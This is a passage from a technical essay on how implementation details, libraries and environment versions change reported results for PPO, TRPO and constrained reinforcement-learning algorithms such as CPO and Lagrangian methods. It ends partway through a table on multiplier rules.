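$$\mathrm{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\; |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\mathrm{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\; |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

AAI and ACLI are each the larger of two differences, not an average as their names suggest. AAI is the larger effect of changing the algorithm, measured once with the optimizations on and once with them off. ACLI is the larger effect of adding the optimizations, measured once for each algorithm. ACLI is at least twice AAI for Walker2d, just under twice for Humanoid, and more than four times for Hopper.

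On Humanoid, the maximum of 444 is the gain for TRPO and doesn't reflect the smaller gain for PPO. The optimizations add only 132 to PPO, which is less than the 224 that separates PPO from TRPO+.

### PPO against TRPO on Humanoid

On Humanoid, PPO scores 220 points higher than plain TRPO but 224 points lower than TRPO with optimizations similar to PPO's. Which algorithm looks better therefore depends on whether researchers use the usual TRPO implementation or add these optimizations.

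The 220 points can be split between algorithm and optimizations in two ways, depending on which changes first:

$$220 = \underbrace{(674 - 586)}_{\text{algorithm: } 88} + \underbrace{(806 - 674)}_{\text{optimizations: } 132} \qquad\qquad 220 = \underbrace{(1030 - 586)}_{\text{optimizations: } 444} + \underbrace{(806 - 1030)}_{\text{algorithm: } -224}$$

PPO's objective adds 88 points without the optimizations and subtracts 224 with them. Its effect depends on the surrounding code, so neither number is the algorithm's true contribution.

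Engstrom and colleagues claim that the optimizations account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. This holds on all three robots under both ways of splitting the gain, although only barely on Walker2d, where the optimizations account for 259 of 501 points under one split. They also claim that, once the use of optimizations is fixed, the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to affect reward significantly. The data support this claim less well. It fits Hopper, where the confidence intervals overlap both with and without optimizations, but not Humanoid, where the intervals are far apart in both cases and TRPO+ earns 28 percent more than PPO. On Walker2d the intervals also don't overlap when both algorithms have optimizations.

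Unequal tuning could explain part of the Humanoid gap. For PPO, the researchers took the optimizations and their settings from OpenAI's repository and searched over only a few other quantities. For TRPO+, they also searched over the optimizations themselves, and they added a schedule for the KL limit as a counterpart to PPO's falling learning rate. The settings they chose for Humanoid also differ in other ways. For example, TRPO+ clips gradients, but PPO's gradient clipping value is −1, which seems to mean clipping was off, even though it is one of the nine optimizations they describe.

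A further experiment suggests that tuning isn't the whole explanation. Engstrom and colleagues removed the clipping from PPO's objective and searched over the optimizations, as they had for TRPO+. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as ordinary PPO and 199 below TRPO+. The comparison is imperfect because removing the clipping may have lowered the reward and better tuning may have offset the loss.

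In the same experiment, PPO without clipping did about as well as PPO with clipping on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper. On Walker2d its score fell from 3,292 to 2,867, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Clipping may well be useful on some tasks, since the unclipped version scored lower there despite a more thorough hyperparameter search. Later summaries often omit these exceptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for instance, reports that PPO without clipping is indistinguishable from the full algorithm and that TRPO with the same additions matches PPO.

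Even researchers who study implementation details can get them wrong. Engstrom et al. thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first versions of PPO and TRPO.

### How far the policy moves

PPO uses clipping to keep each new policy close to the old one, but clipping can't guarantee this. At the start of an update the two policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. The length of that step depends on the optimizer and on how steep the objective is. If the step moves the ratio for a good action past the clipping limit, the objective doesn't pull it back.

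Engstrom and colleagues found that on Humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, both with and without the optimizations. The average KL divergence stayed small, comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07, but it rose during training in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both versions use the same clipped objective, so the difference comes from the other implementation details.

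Network size can have a similar effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017) replaced PPO's policy network, which had two layers of 64 units, with one with layers of 400 and 300. The KL divergence of the updates became about 34 times as large on average. On Hopper the reward fell from 2,790 to 61, which made the problem easy to see. The problem was harder to see in Engstrom's experiment, because two agents can earn similar rewards while their policies change at quite different rates.

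In constrained algorithms such as CPO, the bound on cost grows with the permitted KL divergence. A programmer who checks a new version only by its reward could miss a change in the KL divergence, which the safety argument relies on.

### More than fifty choices

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a much larger ablation. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Before the ablation, they checked that, with the choices set as in OpenAI's code, the program performed about as well as the PPO paper reports.

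Fifty choices with two options each would give about a quadrillion combinations, and most random combinations produce agents that hardly learn. The researchers therefore divided the choices into eight groups, such as network architecture and normalization. In each experiment they varied one group at random, along with the learning rate, and kept everything else close to OpenAI's defaults. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what someone could expect from the best of 20 random tries at tuning the rest of the group. This method finds interactions within a group but can miss those between groups.

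Some of the largest effects came from details that papers rarely mention. Using smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66 percent. With small weights, the agent's first actions are centred on zero and hardly depend on what it observes. Changing how the program maps actions into the permitted range raised performance on HalfCheetah, a running robot, by 30 percent. Normalizing observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper.

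The study also separates the general scheme for choosing initial weights from the scaling of individual layers, which Engstrom's group had changed together with a single switch. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that most general schemes performed about equally well, so the effect probably comes from the scaling of the last layer. They also found that the clipped value loss in OpenAI's PPO worsened performance at every threshold they tried. At least one addition in the reference implementation therefore seems to be a mistake, which faithful copies of the program also contain.

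Effects also varied between tasks. Andrychowicz's group found that normalizing the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found that a form of this normalization helped. Andrychowicz's group suggest that the results differ because their experiment didn't use the clipped value loss. If so, whether one implementation detail helps or hurts can depend on another.

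The choice of algorithm still mattered. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's objective with several others in the same program, and PPO's was the best on four of the five robots and among the best on the fifth. Their experiments started from settings close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured it. But PPO also led on Humanoid and Ant, two robots not used in the original PPO paper, even when each objective had its best settings. The study did not include TRPO, so this result doesn't settle the comparison that Engstrom's group made.

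Andrychowicz and colleagues stressed observation normalization, but they found that the general initialization scheme mattered little and called a falling learning rate secondary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* wrongly credits their study with showing that observation normalization, orthogonal initialization and a falling learning rate explain most of the variance between agents.

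### One algorithm in several codebases

Most researchers get all of these details at once when they choose a library. Henderson and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by running TRPO in three codebases: the original code, OpenAI's Baselines library and rllab, which Achiam and colleagues had used to write CPO. The table shows average reward over five runs, with standard errors, for networks with two layers of 64 units.

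| TRPO codebase | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |

The Baselines version of TRPO was the worst of the three on HalfCheetah and the best on Hopper, so no codebase was best on both tasks. The choice of codebase also affects comparisons between algorithms. PPO, which Henderson and colleagues ran in Baselines, scored 2,201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. That is more than ten times the score of TRPO from the same library, but only 14 percent above the score of the original TRPO code, and this gap is smaller than its standard error.

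The codebases also differed in ways the researchers could not or did not equalize. The rllab version predicts future reward with a linear function because the library offered no neural network for this. In the direct comparison of the three codebases, rllab and the original code collected 20,000 steps before each update, while Baselines collected 5,000. Over two million training steps, Baselines therefore made 400 updates and the other two made 100 each. Henderson and colleagues disclose these differences in their supplement, but the experiment can't separate their effects from those of other features of the code. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) points out that Henderson and colleagues did not investigate which details caused the gaps.

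Results also vary by chance. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent, so that figure probably overstates the difference, but the curves still show that five runs can be misleading. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) uses the same example to argue for more runs.

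The problem is worse when runs tend to either succeed or fail. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines PPO and SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, on 59 robot tasks. On some tasks PPO's scores form a bell curve, but on others they are lopsided or have two peaks. If half of all runs succeeded, two groups of five runs from the same program would differ by at least two successes about a third of the time. Someone comparing two libraries could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in the code.

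### Five PPO libraries on 56 Atari games

Hundal and colleagues designed a larger comparison with these problems in mind. They used differential testing, a software engineering method that gives the same input to several programs that should do the same thing. Any difference in output points to a fault or inconsistency. A reinforcement learning program gives different outputs on different runs, so they treated the algorithm's settings as the input and the distribution of scores over many runs as the output.

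A pilot study of DQN on three Atari games showed large gaps between five implementations. One cause may be the schedule for random exploration. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later.

For the main study they chose PPO and five libraries: OpenAI Baselines, which holds the original program, and Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They set the hyperparameters to match the original paper as closely as possible, apart from leaving out a memory component to save time, and trained five agents per library on each of 56 Atari games. That makes 1,400 agents. To compare scores between games, they rescaled each one so that random play scores 0 and a professional human tester scores 1:

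$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{mean reward over the last 100 training episodes} - \text{random play}}{\text{human play} - \text{random play}}$$

Hundal and colleagues call a score above 1 superhuman. Half of the runs in Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored above 1, compared with fewer than 15 percent in RLlib and Tianshou.

They also estimated the probability that a run from one library would beat a run from another on a randomly chosen game. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the five runs on each game and recomputing the estimate. They called one library better than another if the interval lay above 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75. By this standard, each of the three strong libraries beat both weak ones, and no strong library beat another.

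However, an average over 56 games can hide differences that cancel out. When Hundal and colleagues tested each game separately, the three strong libraries differed significantly in nine games. Stable Baselines3 scored 10,241 in Zaxxon, where the other two scored about 6,000, but only 1,521 in Gopher, where they scored nearly 5,000. In Chopper Command, Baselines scored 841 and the other two scored between 5,500 and 6,100.

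### The frame limit and the remaining differences

Some of the score differences between PPO implementations came from the game environment. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL limited episodes to 108,000 frames, while Baselines used an older version of the game interface that allowed longer episodes. Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines and retrained its agents. The Baselines score in Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the other two libraries' scores. It rose from −13.4 to −3.0 in Double Dunk and from −14.2 to −3.9 in Tennis. After the change, scores in these three games no longer differed significantly between the libraries.

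The score in Atlantis is the total reward in an episode, so an agent that survives can collect more points simply because the episode lasts longer. A researcher who didn't know about the frame limit could have wrongly concluded from the Atlantis result that Baselines contained a far better version of PPO.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes similar problems in an electric-vehicle charging benchmark, with five recurring defects in the reward function, environment model and observation encoding. All of them can occur without an error message, so they can bias a comparison without anyone noticing.

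Results on six games still differed after the frame limits were matched. Hundal and colleagues tested two more possible causes. The libraries clip gradients with different functions, and Baselines averages gradients across parallel processes. Turning off each feature did not remove the differences, so neither seems to be the cause.

Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance. Testing 56 games at the usual threshold of 0.05 should produce about three false positives even if the libraries are identical, and Hundal and colleagues don't mention correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0009. Four of the original nine games (Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull) pass at that threshold. Of the six that still differed after the frame-limit fix, only Chopper Command passes. The other five differences may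 still be real, because the correction is strict and five runs per game give little statistical power, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

*Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation* (hexonfox, 2024) reported the nine games to CleanRL's developers on GitHub, and one reply asked whether the seeds could explain the differences. hexonfox answered that seeds would probably have affected more than six games. But six is already more than the three or so that chance should produce, so this argument doesn't rule out chance for any particular game.

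Another reply pointed to the way programs handle time limits. If a game really ends, the agent can earn no more reward, so the value of what comes next is zero. If a time limit cuts the game short, the agent could have earned more, so the program should use the value function's prediction instead. Baselines and CleanRL treat both cases as real endings, but Stable Baselines3 corrects this.

This could explain games such as Gopher and Zaxxon, where Stable Baselines3 scores differently from the other two. It can't explain Chopper Command, where Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL agree and Baselines scores far below both. Evidence on the importance of time limits is also mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls handling them the most consequential implementation detail, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made no apparent difference on robots with episodes of up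 to 1,000 steps. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL also identified a difference in value clipping as a possible cause, but no explanation has been confirmed for this discrepancy, the clearest one remaining between the three popular versions of PPO.

The strong libraries' similar results are less independent than they look. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL closely matched the details of a particular Baselines program. The similar results therefore show that careful copying works, but not that three teams could read the PPO paper and arrive at the same algorithm.

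Baselines itself has changed a great deal, so "the Baselines version of PPO" does not identify which implementation someone ran. The same ICLR Blog Track post lists PPO's reported Breakout scores as about 275 for the first Baselines implementation, 114 for early versions of its successor and 409 for the final version. These scores come from different sources and may reflect different settings.

### The two weak libraries

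The gap between 50 percent and under 15 percent is the most striking result in Hundal's study. Bugs, configuration mistakes or errors in recording the scores seem more likely to explain it than ordinary implementation choices, so it is probably not a good measure of how much those choices matter.

Tianshou's agents matched the strong libraries in games where points mostly come one at a time, scoring 20.8 in Pong, 33.0 in Freeway and 939.6 in Enduro. They scored far lower in games with larger rewards, such as Atlantis, where they scored 632 and the others scored over 800,000. PPO programs for Atari usually train on clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1, and treat each lost life as the end of an episode. The Tianshou script that rajfly (2024) posted in *Unable to replicate original PPO performance* includes code for both. If the program recorded scores after these changes, good agents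 would appear to play badly.

Breakout fits this explanation well. Its wall has 108 bricks worth one, four or seven points each, and the player has five lives. The strong libraries scored a little over 400, or nearly the whole wall. Counting each brick as one point and each life as a separate episode would reduce that score to roughly 20, and Tianshou scored 20.4. Hundal and colleagues report that Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository, which is consistent with a recording error but doesn't prove it.

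RLlib's agents, by contrast, failed even at simple games, averaging −19.9 in Pong, where −21 is the worst possible score, and 1.9 in Breakout. A post on the RLlib developers' forum, also called *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, reports that the same settings had worked in the three strong libraries. In *Issues reproducing stable-baselines3 PPO performance with rllib*, another user, mjlbach, describes similar trouble on a different task after trying to match every setting. Neither post establishes a cause. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misconfigured RLlib, which could explain its results. The library's developers had not responded to the team's PPO report when the paper was published.

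Hundal and colleagues followed the libraries' own examples closely and still got agents that performed terribly, or seemed to. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used either program as a baseline for a new algorithm could report a large improvement that came entirely from the baseline's poor score.

### When the conclusion changes

To find out how often researchers assume that implementations are interchangeable, Hundal and colleagues searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 for those that had "reinforcement learning" in the title and cited at least two popular libraries, then read the matches. Sixteen papers made this assumption, and seven from other venues brought the total to 23. Some used a library version in place of the original. Others switched between versions of one algorithm within the same study. One study compared a single-agent method with a multi-agent method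 and used a different implementation of SAC for each, even though the reported gap between the methods was small.

The search shows that the practice exists at leading conferences but not how common it is, because Hundal and colleagues don't report how many papers they checked without finding it. The search also doesn't show that any of the 23 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

They did test one such paper, a 2017 study with more than 300 citations that recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. Its authors had used a re-implementation of DDPG. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of its experiments on HalfCheetah with the version in Stable Baselines3:

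- Network size: the 2017 study found that layers of 400 and 300 units were clearly best. In the repetition, two layers of 100 did about as well.
- Reward scale: the 2017 study found that leaving rewards unscaled was clearly best. In the repetition, none of the three scales was better than another.
- Batch size: both studies found that batches of 128 were best.

Two of the three conclusions therefore did not hold. In both cases a clear winner lost its lead, but no ranking reversed. Each setting had only five runs, and failing to find a difference does not show that two settings perform equally well. Showing that would require an equivalence test, which can establish that a difference is smaller than a stated margin.

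The experiment also has a design flaw, because Hundal and colleagues compared their new runs with the results printed in 2017 instead of rerunning the older implementation. Any change in the simulator or other software since then would look like an effect of the DDPG code. The experiment shows that the 2017 advice may not apply to someone using a current library, which is what most readers need to know, but it doesn't prove that the DDPG code is responsible for the difference.

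Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis that follows up Hundal's study, compared the implementations of PPO, SAC and TD3 in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, with five runs per experiment. TD3, like SAC, learns from stored experience. The libraries could largely match the results in the original papers, but their scores sometimes differed significantly from one another under the same settings. Two implementations that reproduce the same published result are therefore not necessarily interchangeable.

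When Janssens matched the settings across libraries, the ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same, although the gaps varied in size and some algorithms that differed clearly in one experiment performed alike in another. The ranking did not hold when each library ran with its own defaults. Janssens used only five runs and far fewer tasks than Hundal's group, but the result suggests that a large lead measured under matched settings may well carry over to another library, while a ranking based on default settings may not.

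## Safe reinforcement learning algorithms compared across libraries

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO and reported that it kept simulated robots closer to their cost limits than a Lagrangian method did. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on OpenAI's Safety Gym tasks and found the opposite. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with CPO is unlikely to explain the difference. Later benchmarks ran the same algorithms in several libraries, which makes it possible to judge how much of the difference came from the tasks and how much from the code.

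### CPO in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three seeds for each. In every task a robot drives to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and Doggo, which walks on four legs. The researchers compared each algorithm with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and defined normalized violation as

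$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}} - d}$$

An algorithm that stays within the limit scores 0, and one that exceeds it by as much as PPO does scores 1. This score differs from normalized cost, $J_c/d$, which later benchmarks use. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, and all three columns are relative to PPO. Cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

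| Algorithm | Violation | Reward | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Suppose PPO averages 125 unsafe steps per episode, 100 over the limit. A violation of 0.593 then corresponds to about 84 unsafe steps, and 0.018 to about 27. Each average covers 54 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but it could easily explain the difference between the two Lagrangian methods.

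CPO also earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below any agent that satisfies it, so the higher reward didn't count in CPO's favour.

The results behind this average differ greatly between robots. CPO's violation was 0.353 on the Point tasks and 0.361 on the Car tasks, but 1.065 on the Doggo tasks, where it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did and earned only 55 percent of PPO's reward. The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit with Doggo, but PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward there and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5 percent of PPO's. Because a robot that barely walks has few chances to hit anything, the Point tasks are better evidence for the Lagrangian approach. TRPO-Lagrangian's violation on those tasks was only 0.014, and it earned 57 percent of PPO's reward.

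### Possible causes of the reversal

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to its approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym's tasks are harder than those in the CPO paper. Their results don't necessarily contradict this, although CPO's violation was 0.757 on the nine easier tasks and only 0.428 on the nine with more hazards. Violation is measured as a share of PPO's cost above the limit, which also rises with the number of hazards, so a smaller share can mean more unsafe steps. OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives PPO a cost of about 58 on CarGoal1 and 194 on the denser CarGoal2. With those costs, violations of 0.757 and 0.428 would mean 25 and 72 unsafe steps over the limit.

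Another possible cause of the violations is the missing failure predictor, which acted as a safety margin in the original experiments. But CPO nearly satisfied its constraints in 2017 even without the predictor, so omitting it would not by itself have caused such large violations on the 2017 tasks. The predictor may matter more where approximation errors are larger.

Harder tasks and a missing component of CPO could explain why CPO did worse, but not why the Lagrangian methods enforced constraints better than in 2017. The Lagrangian baselines had changed. Achiam and colleagues tried two learning rates for the multiplier, whereas Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and combined the multiplier with both TRPO and PPO.

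The two studies also judged safety differently. According to Ray and colleagues, the 2017 study compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. That could have favoured CPO, which is designed to respect the limit at every update, over a Lagrangian method that starts badly and improves. But CPO also did worse on cost rate, which covers all of training, so the change of measure probably wasn't the main reason the results differed.

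Separating these causes would require running CPO with and without the predictor on both sets of tasks and comparing each version with the same Lagrangian implementation. Ray and colleagues tested CPO only without the predictor. Later library comparisons don't isolate its effect either, though they give some idea of how much the rest of the code matters.

### Four algorithms in two or three implementations

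Ji and colleagues compared their library SafePO with older code, including RL-Safety-Algorithms and Ray and colleagues' Safety Starter Agents, on ten tasks. Four are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym. In the other six, a robot earns reward for moving fast but has to respect a speed limit. The algorithms are CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS). FOCOPS solves a constrained problem like CPO's for the policy directly, then fits the neural network to the solution.

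In 17 of the 40 pairs of an algorithm and a task in Ji and colleagues' table, one implementation meets the cost limit of 25 and another exceeds it. Ji and colleagues don't report this count themselves.

| Algorithm | Implementations | Tasks with disagreement (of 10) | Same, ignoring costs within 10% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 3 | 2 |
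| FOCOPS | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 17 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance. Ji and colleagues base the results on 10 evaluations "using over 3 seeds" and give no error bars. On HalfCheetah, SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit with a normalized cost of 1.01, which is too close to 0.99 to distinguish with so few runs.

Lagrangian methods are especially prone to such disagreements because the multiplier pushes cost towards the limit from both sides. If two correct implementations settled exactly at the limit, random variation would be equally likely to put each above or below it, so their results would disagree half the time. With three implementations, this would rise to three times out of four, which may be why TRPO-Lagrangian, which has three, has the most disagreements.

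Ignoring all costs within 20 percent of the limit leaves only five cases. This filter is strict, since it also removes cases where one implementation is just inside the limit and another is far outside. The table below lists normalized costs for the five cases and for FOCOPS on CarGoal1, which the filter removes.

| Algorithm and task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original code |
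|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Walker2d | 0.81 | 1.85 | 0.67 | |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid | 2.38 | 0.01 | 0.79 | |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Walker2d | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.34 | |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 1.50 | 0.77 | | |
| FOCOPS, Swimmer | 1.30 | | | 0.71 |
| FOCOPS, CarGoal1 | 0.93 | | | 2.45 |

On Humanoid, the Safety Starter Agents implementation of TRPO-Lagrangian has almost no cost, but it gets only 5 percent of the reward of unconstrained PPO. The agent probably never learned to run, so it couldn't break the speed limit. The RL-Safety-Algorithms implementation gets 71 percent of PPO's reward at a cost of 0.79, so the algorithm can learn this task safely.

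On CarGoal1, the original FOCOPS code averages about 61 unsafe steps per episode and SafePO's version about 23. Unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost, averages about 60 (a normalized cost of 2.38), so the original code is no safer than PPO, and it earns 21 percent less reward. Whether FOCOPS appears to work on CarGoal1 therefore depends on which of the two implementations is tested.

The original FOCOPS code does much better on the velocity tasks, staying within the limit on all six and earning slightly more reward on average than SafePO's version. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) credits velocity tasks of this kind to the FOCOPS paper. The original code's settings were presumably chosen for such tasks, so unsuitable settings may explain the navigation results better than any difference in the algorithm.

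### What counts as a correct implementation

Ji and colleagues offer the comparison as evidence that SafePO's code is correct, because SafePO performs as well as the other implementations or better. But a correct re-implementation should behave like the original, so better performance is as much a sign of a difference as worse performance. For instance, SafePO's CPO breaks the limit on four tasks, while the version in Safety Starter Agents breaks it on seven.

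Their summary score weakens the check further. It divides average reward by average cost over the ten tasks, so an agent can double its score by cutting its cost from half the limit to a quarter, even though both costs are safe by the benchmark's definition. The score can also be higher for a less safe implementation. SafePO's TRPO-Lagrangian has the highest score of the three, 0.51 against 0.46 and 0.40, but it breaks the limit on five tasks, compared with two for RL-Safety-Algorithms and three for Safety Starter Agents.

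CPO gives the most consistent result, with all three implementations breaking the limit on all four navigation tasks. Ray and colleagues' finding that CPO breaks its constraints in navigation therefore seems robust. Their figure of 0.593, however, probably depends a good deal on their code. Averaged over these tasks, Safety Starter Agents exceeds the limit by 179 percent and SafePO by 52 percent. SafePO's version also earns less reward, 44 percent of PPO's compared with 70 percent for Safety Starter Agents, so it may simply trade more reward for safety.

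### OmniSafe's benchmark

OmniSafe, from the same Peking University group as SafePO, provides a fourth implementation of CPO. Its reported costs are between 0.18 and 21.90 on the six velocity tasks, all below the limit of 25, and between 28.84 and 48.92 on eight navigation tasks, all above it. The same code produced both results, which supports Ray and colleagues' view that the tasks matter. On CarButton1, CPO is unsafe in all four implementations, but to different degrees, with normalized costs of 1.51, 1.75, 3.30 and 3.65.

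OmniSafe's results also help show how much of the disagreement in the SafePO comparison is noise. OmniSafe and SafePO, both from Peking University, disagree about safety in only 4 of the 40 pairs, while SafePO and the older code (Safety Starter Agents, or the original program for FOCOPS) disagree in 14. If random variation near the limit caused most of the disagreements, the two rates should be similar. The difference suggests that code and settings matter, and that libraries from one group tend to share them.

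However, the two sets of results may not be fully independent. On Humanoid, OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 59.56, which gives a normalized cost of 2.38, the same as SafePO's. This could be a coincidence, since most of the other numbers differ.

Unlike the SafePO comparison, OmniSafe's tables include standard deviations, and some are very large. For TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, the standard deviation of the cost is 117, about twice the average. Because cost can't be negative, most results must have been low and a few extremely high. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 55.5 on CarButton1, with a standard deviation of 89.6, while SafePO's version averages about 12. Whether that gap is real depends on how many of the measurements are independent. If 50 evaluations were independent, the standard error would be about 13 and the gap would be clear, but if only five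 separately trained agents count, the standard error would be about 40 and the two libraries might not differ.

These rare, extreme results matter for safety, but some published plots leave them out. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares how algorithms behave during training and describes CPO and PPO-Lagrangian as relatively radical, with high rewards and large swings in cost. Its plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the average. With an average and standard deviation like PPO-Lagrangian's on CarButton1, that would remove every episode with more than about 324 unsafe steps.

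### PPO as a moving yardstick

The OmniSafe team also compared ordinary PPO in three libraries on the velocity tasks, without enforcing the speed limit. The table gives average rewards and standard deviations from OmniSafe, rounded to whole numbers.

| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 ± 658 | 2,607 ± 1,416 | 1,781 ± 781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
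| Hopper | 2,680 ± 922 | 1,835 ± 862 | 839 ± 351 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 ± 608 | 677 ± 190 | 763 ± 170 |
| Swimmer | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |

On Swimmer, PPO scores seven times as high in Stable Baselines3 as in Tianshou, while on Walker2d those two libraries and OmniSafe score similarly. Ji, Zhou and colleagues say that this comparison gives them confidence in OmniSafe's algorithms. OmniSafe's PPO has the highest average on four of the six tasks, which suggests that it has no crippling fault. But with gaps as large as the one on Swimmer, the scores can't confirm that the libraries run the same algorithm. Stable Baselines3 also used separate settings for each task, while OmniSafe used one set for all of them.

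These gaps affect results for safe algorithms too. Ray and colleagues and the SafePO comparison both express reward as a fraction of PPO's reward, so the choice of PPO implementation changes every normalized score. An agent that earns 60 on Swimmer would score 0.22 relative to the PPO in Stable Baselines3 and 1.58 relative to the one in Tianshou. Judged by the first score, the agent seems to lose most of its reward to the constraint, but judged by the second, it seems to outperform the unconstrained agent.

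### Different environments under the same name

Results from Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, are not directly comparable, even when the tasks share a name. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots in Safety-Gymnasium to stop them from oscillating excessively. They also replaced the outdated software layer between Safety Gym and MuJoCo, the physics simulator that both suites use. A robot that oscillates less can probably pass closer to a hazard without touching it, so the same algorithm might earn more reward under the same safety limit. Papers usually shorten both `Safexp-PointGoal1-v0` (Safety Gym) and `SafetyPointGoal1-v0` (Safety-Gymnasium) to PointGoal1.

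In another case, a modified environment kept its original identifier. The experiments for CVPO, the algorithm that learns from stored experience, used a modified version of Safety Gym. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the code release for a later algorithm, adopted that version to speed up training. Users who follow its instructions install the copy of Safety Gym in CAL's own repository and then train on `Safexp-PointButton1-v0`, the same identifier that OpenAI's original suite uses. Two researchers can therefore run a task with the same name but get different simulations, depending on which copy they installed.

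zifanwu states that all the baselines in the CAL paper ran in the modified environment, so the comparison within that paper is fair in this respect. Problems arise when someone copies a number from the paper into a table of results from the original Safety Gym or from Safety-Gymnasium.

CAL's code also includes CVPO's formula for converting an episode cost limit into a limit on discounted cost, but applies it only to the Safety Gym tasks. For its other robot tasks, the code compares its estimate of discounted cost directly with the user's `cost_lim` setting. If the discount factor is below 1, the same setting is therefore much looser on those tasks.

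### Sensitivity to the multiplier and the cost limit

Even within a single library, which of two methods performs better can depend on the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues used OmniSafe to study PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds for each setting and 2,480 runs in total. They first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the best reward achievable at each level of cost. They then compared two automatic rules for adjusting the multiplier, gradient ascent and a PID controller, at two cost limits per task.

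Runs with fixed multipliers showed that the same cost limit can be much more restrictive on one task than on another. On PointCircle1, reward falls steeply when the cost limit drops below about 20, but raising the limit above that adds little. On PointButton1, reward rises with cost at a fairly steady rate. A result at a limit of 25 is therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform at 10.

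The table shows average costs and standard deviations for the two rules on three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit 10: gradient ascent | Limit 10: PID | Limit 25: gradient ascent | Limit 25: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
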